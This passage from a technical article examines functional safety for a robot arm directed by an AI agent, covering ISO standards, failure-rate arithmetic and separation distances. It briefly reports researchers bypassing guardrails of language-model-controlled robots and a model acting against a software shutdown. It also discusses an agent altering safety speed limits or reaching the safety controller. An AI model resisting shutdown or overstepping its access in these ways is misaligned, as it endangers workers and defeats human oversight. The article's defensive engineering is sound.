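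The technology class describes whether engineers know how to develop and review the AI for safety. For Class I, the existing functional safety standards suffice. For Class II, they cover only part of the work, but engineers can name further requirements, methods and tests to cover the rest. For Class III, nobody knows such methods. One product can contain several classes. In TR 5469's example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network are Class I, while the network itself is more likely Class II or III.

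At level D, a designer may use AI of any class, because ordinary risk reduction protects people without relying on the AI. For levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no known way to use Class III AI and allows only models that finished learning during development.

A general language model belongs in Class III on any cautious reading. To reach Class II, its developers would have to set bounds on the situations it will face and show that their test data cover every hazard in the risk assessment. Developers could attempt this for a detector that only reports whether a person is in a marked area. An agent accepts any sentence anyone types, so its developers cannot set those bounds, and level D is the only level left for it.

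Restricting the agent to planning is not enough to put it at level D. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, meaning how often the safety function has to act, and the agent at the bench does that. If the designer claimed a lower Performance Level because the agent usually waits for the hand to leave, the protection would partly depend on the agent. The risk assessment avoided this because it assumed that the gripper will come down while a hand is there. On that assumption, the required Performance Level stays the same however badly the agent plans, and level D is defensible as long as the segregation holds.

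### An agent that advises

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI adviser that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. A separate emergency shutdown runs on a conventional safety logic solver and does not use the prediction, so the designers classify the AI as level D. That classification holds only if operators cannot delay the shutdown because of a reassuring forecast. If they can, the AI indirectly affects the safety function, and level C fits better.

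Under the same condition, the agent at the bench may request a stop or a lower speed, but it may never cancel, postpone or shorten one. A wrong request then delays production, and if the agent misses one, the person still has the curtain's full protection. The designer must not lower the curtain's required PL on account of the agent's help, because that would make the agent part of the safety function. Too many false requests also become a hazard over time, because people tend to disable devices that keep interrupting them.

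TR 5469 treats human supervision as useful but warns that it sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can introduce new risks. In its example, a driver who does not know the road is icy wonders why the automated car is going so slowly and takes over. Some designers would rather have a person approve each command, but an operator who approves sixty an hour will probably stop reading them closely. The approval also comes before the movement, so someone may put a hand on the bench after the command has been approved.

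### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to the original proposal, in *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems* from the British standards body BSI, the specification is needed because the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. BSI reports that the drafting group combines ISO/IEC's AI committee with IEC's functional safety committee.

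The specification covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI, and AI as a tool for designing and verifying safety functions. The bench is in the second group. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use the document together with the applicable functional safety standards. It will therefore not replace ISO 13849-1 or offer a shortcut to a Performance Level.

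TS 22440 was still a draft in October 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the specification appears, designers have the 2024 report, TR 5469, and whatever their own sector's standards allow, which is often little. TR 5469 notes that some functional safety standards forbid AI. A guidance document on machine learning in machinery does not cover safety-related sensors and control systems that use AI, or machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, according to the abstract reproduced by AI Standards Hub (2021).

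### Why instructions and training are not enough

A developer can tell the agent never to move the robot while a hand is in view, and the model's provider can train it to avoid harming people. Both measures are useful because they make dangerous commands rarer. But a safety function must meet a stricter requirement, and the agent doesn't meet it for several connected reasons.

The model's failures are systematic. If it mistakes a flesh-coloured glove for part of the workpiece, it and every copy of it will tend to do so whenever that glove appears in that light. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same image may produce nine safe commands and then a dangerous one. Although this looks like a random hardware failure, the odds depend on the image and the wording, so a failure rate measured in one workshop is a poor guide to the rate in another.

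A systematic failure is also harder to correct in a trained model than in ordinary software. An engineer who finds a faulty line in a safety program changes it and retests the parts that depend on it. TR 5469 points out that training data added against one risk can weaken the measures against others, and that engineers cannot test the effect for each risk separately. After retraining for the glove, the developer would have to check that the model still recognises a bare hand.

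Such checks are incomplete because there is no specification to test against. For a guard door, an engineer can write down the required response to each state of the switch and test every one. In machine learning, the choice of training data takes the place of that specification. Nobody can list all the camera images in which the goal "keep the arm away from people" should lead to a stop. Testers of ordinary software also use the program's structure to choose test cases. A trained network has no such structure, so a tester can run every line of its code without learning how it will respond to an unfamiliar scene.

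The agent is also vulnerable to common-cause failure, because it depends on the same sensors, model and computer as the command it would have to stop. If glare hides the hand when the agent plans the movement, it also hides the hand when the agent checks the plan. Asking the model to "look again" relies on the same training and usually the same image. If the computer freezes after sending a goal, the arm can keep moving towards the tray while the program that should stop it does nothing.

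The response time has no dependable upper limit either, since a busy server can delay any reply. A faster local model would reduce the delay, but it would still have the systematic errors, the missing specification and the shared camera.

Deliberate interference further weakens the case for relying on the model. In tests, researchers have bypassed the guardrails of robots controlled by language models. In another experiment, a model controlling a robot acted against a software shutdown. Neither result gives a failure rate for a workshop, but a protective function should work regardless of the model's inputs or its current task.

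### What testing can and cannot show

A developer might accept all this and propose to test the agent until the failure rate is low enough. The sum for such a test is short. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the developer needs that probability to be no more than 5%:

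e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of PL d, T is about 3 million hours. One arm would have to run continuously for about 340 years without a dangerous failure.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Upper limit of | Failure-free hours | One arm | 100 arms in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | PL b | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
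| 10⁻⁶ | PL d | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | PL e | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |

If one failure occurs during the PL d test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. A hundred arms could in theory finish a failure-free test in 3.4 years, but the provider will probably have replaced the model by then, and the hours collected with the old version do not prove anything about the new one.

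The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every dangerous failure and that the test resembles later use. TR 5469 calls this resemblance a key assumption of any statistical argument for AI. Three million hours of loading steel brackets would be no evidence that the arm is safe when someone asks it to hold a knife. Makers of conventional safety equipment don't rely on such a test, because they can calculate random failure rates from component data and review the design separately. There is no comparable way to break the problem down for an agent.

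Developers can shorten the test by including more of the rare, severe events than would occur naturally, as TR 5469 suggests, and by running many simulated benches at once. This is a good way to find faults, but to turn the results into an hourly rate, the developer must know how often each rare event occurs in the workshop and show that the simulator reproduces what the camera would see. Both tasks are hardest for events that nobody thought of.

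Another proposal is to leave the agent imperfect and put a filter behind it. Suppose the agent issues 60 commands an hour, one in 1,000 is hazardous, and the filter catches 99% of those:

60 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 6 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous commands per hour

One hazardous command gets past the filter about every ten weeks of continuous operation, a rate 600 times the upper limit of PL d. To get below that limit, the filter would have to miss at most one hazardous command in 60,000. The calculation assumes that one in 1,000 of the agent's commands is hazardous. That is generous to the agent compared with the share of dangerous plans that Zhang and colleagues counted, although their tasks contained dangers by design and most cycles at the bench contain none.

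The filter's 99% detection rate has to hold for the hazardous commands that this agent produces, which may differ from those in the filter's test set. If the agent and the filter misread the same image, the filter will miss the hazardous commands that result. The agent may also reword a rejected command and try again. If the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each attempt, allowing up to ten attempts raises the chance that the command gets through from 1% to nearly 10%. A command checker can do better by enforcing fixed limits, such as a speed cap, that don't require judging the scene.

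Comparing 6 × 10⁻⁴ directly with a PFH overstates the danger, because a hazardous command causes an injury only if someone is within reach and unable to get away. Suppose a hand is in the gripper's space for a tenth of the time, and the person fails to pull it back in half of those cases. The injury rate is then 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one injury in just under four years of continuous running. This estimate may be too low, because the agent sends most of its commands to the holder soon after a person has loaded it, when the hand is most likely to be nearby.

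If a light curtain is added whose stop function fails dangerously once in a million hours, and only a yearly test reveals the failure, the function is out of order 0.44% of the time on average. The injury rate then falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one injury in about 870 years. Multiplying the figures is valid because the curtain does not fail for the same reasons as the agent. It would not be valid for a second opinion from the same model, which could fail for the same reasons as the first.

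### Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing hardware protection is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If the strong beam ran without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against such errors. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

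The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. In the two at Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software did not register the correction. The Therac-20 had the same programming error, but its hardware protection worked, so the error only blew fuses.

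AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. Yet it gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy. The analysis treated a systematic failure as a random one, and no test could have supported so small a number.

Software can be part of a safety function, despite the Therac-25 accidents. Modern safety controllers run software, and AECL's development methods for the Therac-25 were poor even for their time. A safety controller's program is small and has a written specification, so independent reviewers can check the program against it. An agent is harder to check than the Therac-25's software was, because its errors are not in a line of code that somebody could eventually find.

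### The case for learned perception

There is a serious argument for using some AI in safety functions. A light curtain guards one plane and cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. A camera with a trained detector could protect someone who approaches an open bench from any side. It could also cause fewer needless stops, which would give people less reason to defeat it. Person detection can also be narrow enough to specify. TR 5469 mentions IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensing equipment. That standard helps to define person detection in measurable terms, such as the number of pixels or samples that must return a value within a stated tolerance. An engineer can apply such a definition to a trained detector as well as to conventional software.

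*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes the argument for cars. A learned perception system may fail without any sign of trouble, so the paper adds a monitor that engineers can verify, which detects the failure and triggers the safe state. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the monitor then counts as the safety mechanism. This design is reasonable where a monitor can recognise the failure, but engineers then have to show that the monitor can detect when a pedestrian is missing from the detector's output. The argument gives no reason to trust the learned component alone.

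Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, go further and put a trained detector directly into the stop function of a robot. Despite the title, no language model runs while the robot works. During design, the researchers prompt a language model to act as a senior safety expert, interpret ISO 13849-1 and extract the quantities for a rule, which engineers then verify:

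d ≥ v_max × T_stop + d_offset

Here d is the distance between person and robot, v_max their greatest relative speed, T_stop the time from taking the image to the stop signal, and d_offset a margin, for example 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. The language model is a development tool at level B1, while the detector that applies the rule is at A1. The check by engineers is necessary because ISO 13849-1 does not set separation distances, which ISO 13855 covers, and Huang and colleagues report no test of how reliably the model extracts such rules.

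At run time, two identical computer boards each run a neural network that finds people in the camera image. Each board calculates the distance to each person and orders a stop if someone is too close, or a lower speed if someone is in a warning zone. The boards monitor each other's voltage and exchange regular signals to show that they are working. The design aims for Category 3 and PL d. In Category 3, no single fault may cause the loss of the safety function, and the system should, where reasonably practicable, detect the fault by the next time the function is needed.

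The timing results are good. Over 10,000 detection cycles in three scenes, the average time to a decision was 35 to 40 ms and the longest was 57.66 ms. If the arm moves at 1 m/s towards a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the longest delay adds 15 cm to the required distance between them. An agent that took one to ten seconds to decide would add 2.6 to 26 metres. But 57.66 ms is only the longest delay observed in about six minutes of operation (10,000 cycles of 35 ms). A guaranteed worst case would also require an analysis of the hardware and software.

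Huang and colleagues also injected faults. The system detected a hung neural processor in about 2 ms, a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms and a lost signal from the other board in 52 ms. Detecting a sensor fault took 2 seconds because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A restarting board was unavailable for about 40 seconds, which left no backup if the other board developed a fault during that time.

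The paper does not report how often the detector misses a person. It also gives no PFH for the stop function, so the results do not show whether the system would reach PL d. Huang and colleagues do not claim certification and call the design a path towards it.

In their tests of more ambitious tasks, performance dropped quickly as the question became less concrete. They used a workstation instead of the boards to run models that flag unusual objects or dangerous behaviour. They measured the probability that a model ranks an abnormal example above a normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and the score on one set of objects was 0.45.

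### Whether two identical boards are enough

The two boards have separate memory, storage and power supplies, so if one loses power or hangs, the other can still stop the robot. This duplication protects against many hardware faults, but not against faults in the shared design. Both boards use the same type of chip, the same software and the same trained network. If the network fails to recognise a crouching person in a dark coat, it fails on both boards at the same moment, and their status signals continue as normal.

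Suppose each detector misses one person in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million. With identical networks and similar views, the combined figure stays close to one in 1,000, so the second board gives almost no extra protection against this failure. Two identical channels can pass the points score in the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, which requires 65 of 100 points and gives only 20 for diversity. The detector would still have to meet the standard's separate requirements on systematic failures.

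TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example through different development teams, training data, hardware or sensors. Different training data alone may not help much if both networks tend to fail on the same scenes. A laser scanner beside the camera is a stronger choice, because it measures distance and does not need to recognise a person. The designer could then assign the performance level to the scanner and use the camera to slow the arm earlier.

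Supporters of AI in safety functions can point to fixed detectors that have one measurable task, respond in milliseconds and are surrounded by conventional hardware. Such detectors may well earn a Performance Level once somebody has measured how often they miss detections under realistic conditions, and in the European Union an outside assessor may have to examine them. An agent that writes programs, accepts any request and replies in seconds has hardly any of these properties, so the case for detectors gives little support to using an agent as a safety function.

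### Permissions at the bench

The designer keeps the curtain and places the agent at level D. The permissions follow from whether a wrong action could weaken the protection.

| Action | Agent's permission |
|---|---|
| Choose the part, the tray and the order of the work | Allowed |
| Choose a speed | Allowed, below a limit that the safety controller monitors |
| Request a stop or a lower speed | Allowed at any time |
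| Restart after a protective stop | Only after a person has reset the stop at the bench |
| Change the safety speed limit, bypass the curtain or edit the safety program | No access |

"No access" must be enforced physically or technically. An agent that has been told to leave the safety controller alone is still not level D if the controller's programming port is on the same network as the agent's computer and the password is in a file the agent can read. The simplest remedy is to unplug the programming cable after commissioning and lock the cabinet.

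## Designing safety functions that work without the agent

The agent at the bench has no access to the safety controller, so the protection cannot depend on anything the agent infers or plans. It has to use what sensors measure, such as joint speed, gripper position or whether a light beam is interrupted. This simplifies the design in one respect, because safety circuits can stop the arm whenever it exceeds a set speed, whether the cause is a careless program, a misread photograph or a typing error.

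### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In a Category 0 stop, the safety circuit immediately cuts power to the motors, and the brakes bring the arm to rest. The arm may leave its planned path because the drives no longer coordinate the joints. In a Category 1 stop, the drives first bring the arm to a controlled stop, and the circuit then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on so that the motors hold the arm in position.

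The stop categories suit different agent errors. A program written by the agent may send the robot controller so many targets that the controller hangs and can no longer brake the arm. A Category 0 stop is the right response because it doesn't need the controller. If the agent sends the gripper to the holder while a hand is there, the controller still works, so a Category 1 stop keeps the arm on a known path. Category 2 suits routine loading, when the agent may repeat a "pick" command while the person is still seating the part.

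A Category 1 stop needs a backup in case the drives fail to brake. ManualsLib's copy of the ABB manual *Safety application examples* describes a stop triggered by an emergency-stop button or a light curtain. A function called Safe Stop 1 monitors whether the drive comes to rest within a set time. If it doesn't, the safety circuit removes the power anyway. The bench arm stops this way when a hand breaks the beam.

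### Safety functions in the drives and the robot

Drives usually remove power from the motor through a function called safe torque off. It blocks the signals that switch the drive's transistors, so the motor cannot produce torque even though the drive is still connected to the mains. Safe torque off does not brake the motor, so a raised arm also needs mechanical brakes.

Other functions monitor the arm while it has power and trigger a stop if it exceeds a limit. For each function, the table lists the errors whose effects it contains at the bench.

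| Function | What it does | Agent error it contains | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Keeps the motors from producing torque | Any motion command sent after a stop | A part slipping from the gripper |
| Safely limited speed | Stops the arm if it exceeds a set speed | A new program that runs too fast | Slow crushing |
| Monitored standstill | Leaves the power on but cuts it if a joint moves | A repeated "pick" while a hand is in the holder | The gripper opening or closing |
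| Software limits on space | Stop the arm at the edge of a permitted volume | A target such as "the next table" | Anything inside the volume |
| Emergency stop | Stops the arm when a person presses a button | Any error that somebody notices in time | Errors that are too fast or go unnoticed |

ISO 10218-1:2025 defines more safety functions than the 2011 edition did. Hartmann and colleagues list monitored speed, monitored standstill, software limits and dynamic limits. A dynamic limit can change while the robot works, so it could shrink the permitted volume while someone stands at the bench. These functions run in the safety-rated part of the robot's control system. A speed setting in the motion planner may look similar on a screen, but a program written by the agent could change it or bypass the planner.

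A limit on the arm's workspace needs a margin because the arm keeps moving after crossing it. Suppose the arm travels at 1 m/s, the control system takes 50 ms to detect the crossing, and braking at a constant rate takes another 300 ms. The arm then moves 50 mm before it starts to brake and 150 mm while braking. The integrator must set the limit at least 200 mm inside the true boundary, plus the length of the longest object the gripper can carry.

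Even when the arm is stopped, an "open gripper" command could drop an object on someone's hand. To prevent this, the safety controller can block the gripper's valve while anything interrupts the light curtain, and a spring can keep the jaws closed if the power fails. But jaws that stay closed can trap a finger, so the integrator has to limit the gripping force or provide a manual release.

The emergency stop is the only function in the table that depends on a person, who has to notice the error, decide that it is serious and reach the button. If this takes one second, an arm moving at 1 m/s will have travelled a metre. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, therefore treats the button as a supplement to other protection. A designer cannot use the emergency stop to justify leaving out the curtain, even if the person at the bench watches every movement.

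### Detection, evaluation and reaction

A safety function has three parts: detecting the dangerous condition, evaluating what should happen, and reacting to bring the machine to its safe state. At the bench, the light curtain detects the hand, the safety controller evaluates the signal, and the robot's stop circuit, drives and brakes react. The function fails if any part fails, so the designer adds their failure rates.

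Each part gets a Category from ISO 13849-1, which describes how its circuit behaves when something breaks. These Categories are unrelated to the stop categories. The table draws on DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, and includes the highest PL a circuit of each Category can reach.

| Category | Main principle | Time to dangerous failure | Diagnostic coverage | Highest PL |
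|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Parts suited to the expected stresses | Low to medium | None | b |
| 1 | Well-tried components | High | None | c |
| 2 | One channel with regular tests | Low to high | Low to medium | d |
| 3 | No single fault disables the function | Low to high | Low to medium | e |
| 4 | An accumulation of undetected faults does not disable it either | High | High | e |

The mean time to dangerous failure describes the quality of the components in one channel. The standard classifies 3 to 10 years as low, 10 to 30 as medium and more than 30 as high. These are statistical averages, so a component with a value of 50 years may fail sooner.

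For parts that wear with use, the value depends on how often they operate. Makers state a number of operations, called B10D, after which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. The formula is

mean time to dangerous failure = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

Suppose the safety controller switches a pair of contactors every time a hand enters. At 120 times an hour, over two shifts on 240 days a year, the contactors operate 460,800 times a year. With a B10D of 1.3 million, the mean time to dangerous failure is about 28 years, just too short for Category 4, and the contactors need replacing after 2.8 years. An agent that often drives the arm into its speed limit would wear them out sooner. Monitored standstill avoids this wear during loading because the power stays on.

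Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit detects by itself. With two contactors in series, the safety controller can check after every stop whether both have opened, and prevent a restart if one has welded shut. Coverage below 60% is rated "none", and coverage of 99% or more is rated "high".

The score for resistance to common-cause failures covers eight typical countermeasures and applies to Categories 2, 3 and 4. A design needs at least 65 points to pass, and a higher score does not improve the PL.

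The designer uses a chart or software to determine the PFH and the PL from the Category, the time to dangerous failure and the diagnostic coverage. A Category 3 circuit with high-quality parts and medium diagnostic coverage typically reaches PL d.

### A worked example from Siemens

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the figures from a Siemens application example. In the example, a person presses an emergency-stop button, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and two contactors cut the power in a Category 0 stop.

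| Part | Components | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button with two monitored contacts | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |

Under ISO 13849-1, the sum is

9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour

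This is about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of continuous operation. PL e requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and the example's rate is about 7% of that limit. More than two thirds of the total comes from the evaluation, where the processor contributes 2 × 10⁻⁹, the input module 1 × 10⁻⁹ and the output module 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The same hardware has a total PFH of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ under IEC 62061, which corresponds to SIL 3. The figure for the contactors is five times as high as under ISO 13849-1, probably in large part because the calculation assumes that 10% of dangerous failures affect both contactors at once. The figure for the button is nearly eight times lower. Both totals correspond to the highest level for machinery, but the gap between them shows that a PFH is an estimate whose third digit means little.

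The result does not apply to the bench, where a light curtain replaces the button and the robot's own stop circuit replaces the contactors. Suppose the curtain has a PFH of 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the robot maker states 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the stop circuit, which is within PL d. With the Siemens value for the evaluation, the total is 1.65 × 10⁻⁷, so the function reaches only PL d. The stop circuit accounts for over 90% of the total, and a better curtain or controller would not raise the function above PL d.

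To reach PL e with this robot, a designer could fit two monitored contactors in its power supply, as in the Siemens example. The brakes would then be part of the safety function and need their own failure data, and the robot maker would have to permit frequent power cuts. Using the slide that keeps hands out of the arm's reach may be simpler.

### How far away the light curtain has to be

Even a stop function that never fails is useless if the hand reaches the gripper before the arm has stopped. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard. In the form that engineers used for many years, the formula is

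S = K × T + C

S is the separation distance and K the speed at which a person or a hand approaches. T is the total time from when the beam is interrupted until the robot stops. C allows for how far a hand can pass through the curtain before the beams detect it. For a curtain that reliably detects objects of diameter d, where d is at most 40 mm, C is 8 × (d − 14) in millimetres.

At the bench, T has four components:

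| Component | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Safety input | 10 ms |
| Safety controller's program cycle | 40 ms |
| Arm braking to standstill | 300 ms |
| Total | 361 ms |

The three electronic delays are the longest that Ding and colleagues list for similar equipment. The braking time is assumed for this example, and an integrator needs the value for the actual arm. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 requires makers to supply stopping data at 33, 66 and 100% of maximum speed, payload and extension for robots without a function that limits stopping time or distance. The integrator should use the worst of these values for the speeds, payloads and extensions that the safety functions permit, because an agent may combine full speed with the heaviest part.

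With K = 1,600 mm/s and a curtain that detects objects of 30 mm, the distance is

S = 1,600 × 0.361 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 578 + 128 ≈ 706 mm

A hand can move faster than the standard's walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, so the designer starts with 2,000 mm/s, which gives a distance of 850 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the standard allows a recalculation with 1,600 mm/s, but the distance must not fall below 500 mm.

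The current edition, from 2024, keeps this rule but changes the formula. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives it as

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

D_DS replaces C and is the farthest a person can reach through, over or under the detection zone. Z covers factors such as measurement errors. T now includes a tolerance, and an integrator who measures T has to use the highest of ten readings.

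For reaching through a curtain, the new edition still gives 128 mm at the bench. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) quotes the new formula for coarser sensors, 12 × (d − 40) + 208 for objects between 40 and 55 mm. At 40 mm this gives 208 mm, the same as the older formula. The 706 mm result therefore holds under the current edition if nobody can reach further over or under the curtain and if Z and the tolerance are zero. A 10% tolerance on T would add 58 mm.

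At 706 mm, someone who places a part in the holder every 30 seconds has to reach almost a full arm's length each time, which is awkward. A finer curtain that detects a 14 mm finger reduces C to zero and the distance to 578 mm. Every 100 ms cut from the braking time allows the curtain to be 160 mm closer. The distance also has to start from the tip of whatever the gripper holds. If the agent picks up a bar that sticks out 300 mm towards the person, a curtain positioned for the empty gripper is 300 mm too close.

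### Speed and separation monitoring

A light curtain has a fixed position and stops the arm when someone crosses it, however fast the arm is moving. In speed and separation monitoring, a safety-rated sensor measures how far away a person is, and the safety system slows or stops the arm as they approach the bench, even if the agent has decided to move quickly.

The distance formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2:2025 has made such formulas binding by placing them in a normative annex. The protective separation distance is

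S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table applies it to the bench arm at two speeds. The calculation assumes that the safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, that the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s at constant deceleration, and that a three-dimensional camera system detects objects of 55 mm. The values for C and Z_d follow DGUV's example for such a sensor.

| Term | Meaning | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
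|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks until the arm has stopped | 640 mm | 280 mm |
| S_r | Distance the arm travels before it starts to brake | 100 mm | 25 mm |
| S_s | Distance the arm travels while braking | 150 mm | 9 mm |
| C | How far a forearm can reach in before detection | 388 mm | 388 mm |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 105 mm | 105 mm |
| Z_r | Uncertainty about the arm's position | 10 mm | 10 mm |
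| S_p | Total | 1,393 mm | 817 mm |

Reducing the speed to a quarter shortens the required separation distance by only about 40%, since C and the uncertainties stay the same. Even at the lower speed, the arm must begin stopping when a person is 0.8 metres away. Speed and separation monitoring therefore lets people walk past a working arm, but the arm needs a monitored standstill when a hand and the gripper are at the holder together.

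The choice of sensor matters almost as much as the speed. In DGUV's worked example, a fixed zone around an industrial robot requires 973 mm with a sensor that detects 55 mm objects and 1,450 mm with one that detects 70 mm objects. The coarser sensor may miss an outstretched arm, so the designer has to add the arm's full 850 mm. DGUV also tested people in a simulated workplace and found that floor markings combined with warning areas effectively kept them out of the stop zone.

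For mobile machines, ISO 13855 now has its own calculation for a hazard that moves towards the person, a change that BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024) lists among the main ones. Pilz gives the additional term as

S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t²

v₀ is the machine's speed at detection, a its possible acceleration, d its deceleration, t_m the braking time and t the reaction time of the safety control system. For the arm moving at 1 m/s without accelerating, S_M is 250 mm, equal to S_r plus S_s. If the agent has just ordered an acceleration of 5 m/s², the last term adds 25 mm. The formula therefore accounts for a command already under way when the sensor detects the person.

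### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting allows the arm to touch someone but keeps the contact below set limits. ISO/TS 15066 listed pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body, and Hartmann and colleagues found the same values in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. Separate limits apply to transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, and quasi-static contact, in which the arm clamps the body part against something.

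A force limit leads to a speed limit through the energy of the collision. If the moving masses compress the tissue like a spring, the kinetic energy ½μv² becomes spring energy F²/(2k), and solving for the speed gives

v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, m_H its effective mass and m_R that of the robot, which is half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. For a hand, the specification gives a stiffness of 75 N/mm, a mass of 0.6 kg and a force limit of 140 N when clamped, or 280 N for a brief impact. Suppose the bench arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, so that m_R is 12 kg. Then μ is 0.57 kg, and

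v = 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s

The arm's normal speed of 1 m/s is within this limit if the hand is free to move away. But the main hazard at the bench is the gripper pressing a hand into the holder. The hand cannot recoil, so the tissue must absorb the energy of the full 12 kg, and the lower force limit applies. The same energy calculation then gives a speed limit of about 0.15 m/s, so the arm's normal speed is almost seven times too high. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the motors continuing to push after contact.

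Integrators therefore have to measure the actual forces and pressures. They can also round the gripper's edges and enlarge or pad its contact surfaces. The 2025 edition requires a separate risk assessment of contact with the face or head. For a fast arm, Hartmann and colleagues expect that speed and separation monitoring or ordinary spatial separation will often remain the better choice. At the bench, the integrator could combine the methods. Safely limited speed would hold the arm to 0.15 m/s near the holder and allow 1 m/s elsewhere when nobody is near.

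### Objects that make contact dangerous

Distances and force limits are valid only if the integrator knows what the gripper is holding. If the agent picks up a knife, a force of 140 N may act on an edge 10 mm long and 0.2 mm wide. This produces a pressure of 7,000 N/cm², more than twenty times the limits of 190 to 300 N/cm² for the hand. The arm can therefore cause a deep cut while staying within its speed and force limits.

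Heat is another gap in protection, as the risk assessment found. ISO 13855 doesn't apply to ejected materials, heat, fumes, the failure of mechanical parts or falls due to gravity (ISO, 2024). Hard braking can add to the risk by throwing a loosely held part out of the gripper and through the curtain.

The most dependable protection is to limit what the agent can pick up. The integrator can store blades and hot parts outside the arm's reach and shape the gripper jaws to hold only the intended part. If the process requires hot parts, a temperature sensor connected to the safety controller can keep a gate closed until they cool. A solid screen stops a part that flies out of the gripper. A camera model that checks for knives is a useful extra measure, but its misses would be systematic failures, like the agent's.

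### Protecting the safety parameters

Many of these functions depend on numbers stored in the safety controller or the robot, such as the maximum speed, the corners of the permitted volume and the time allowed for a stop. If somebody changes one of them to a wrong value, the hardware can apply that value without any fault, and the PFH does not account for the error.

Suppose someone asks the agent for faster work, and it raises the monitored speed limit from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. With the same braking force, the arm takes 0.6 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. The required separation distance grows from 706 mm to 1,186 mm, but the light curtain stays where it is. A hand could reach the gripper before it stops, and the screen would show no fault.

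Hartmann and colleagues report that both parts of ISO 10218:2025 have new rules for such parameters, including checksums, configuration checks and protection against unauthorised changes. A checksum is a short number that the controller calculates from all the parameters. If one of them changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. The integrator records it after testing the cell, and anyone can later compare the record with the number on the display to detect a corrupted memory chip, a wrong backup file or an undocumented change.

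A checksum does not prevent deliberate changes, because anyone who loads new parameters through the normal software also gets a valid new checksum. Access control has to prevent them, for instance with a password known to few people and a key switch on the cabinet. An agent that can use a computer may open the configuration software as a person would, so the safety controller should accept new parameters only while someone turns the key. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), the German guide to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, has separate sections on setting parameters by software and on remote access.

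### Reset and restart

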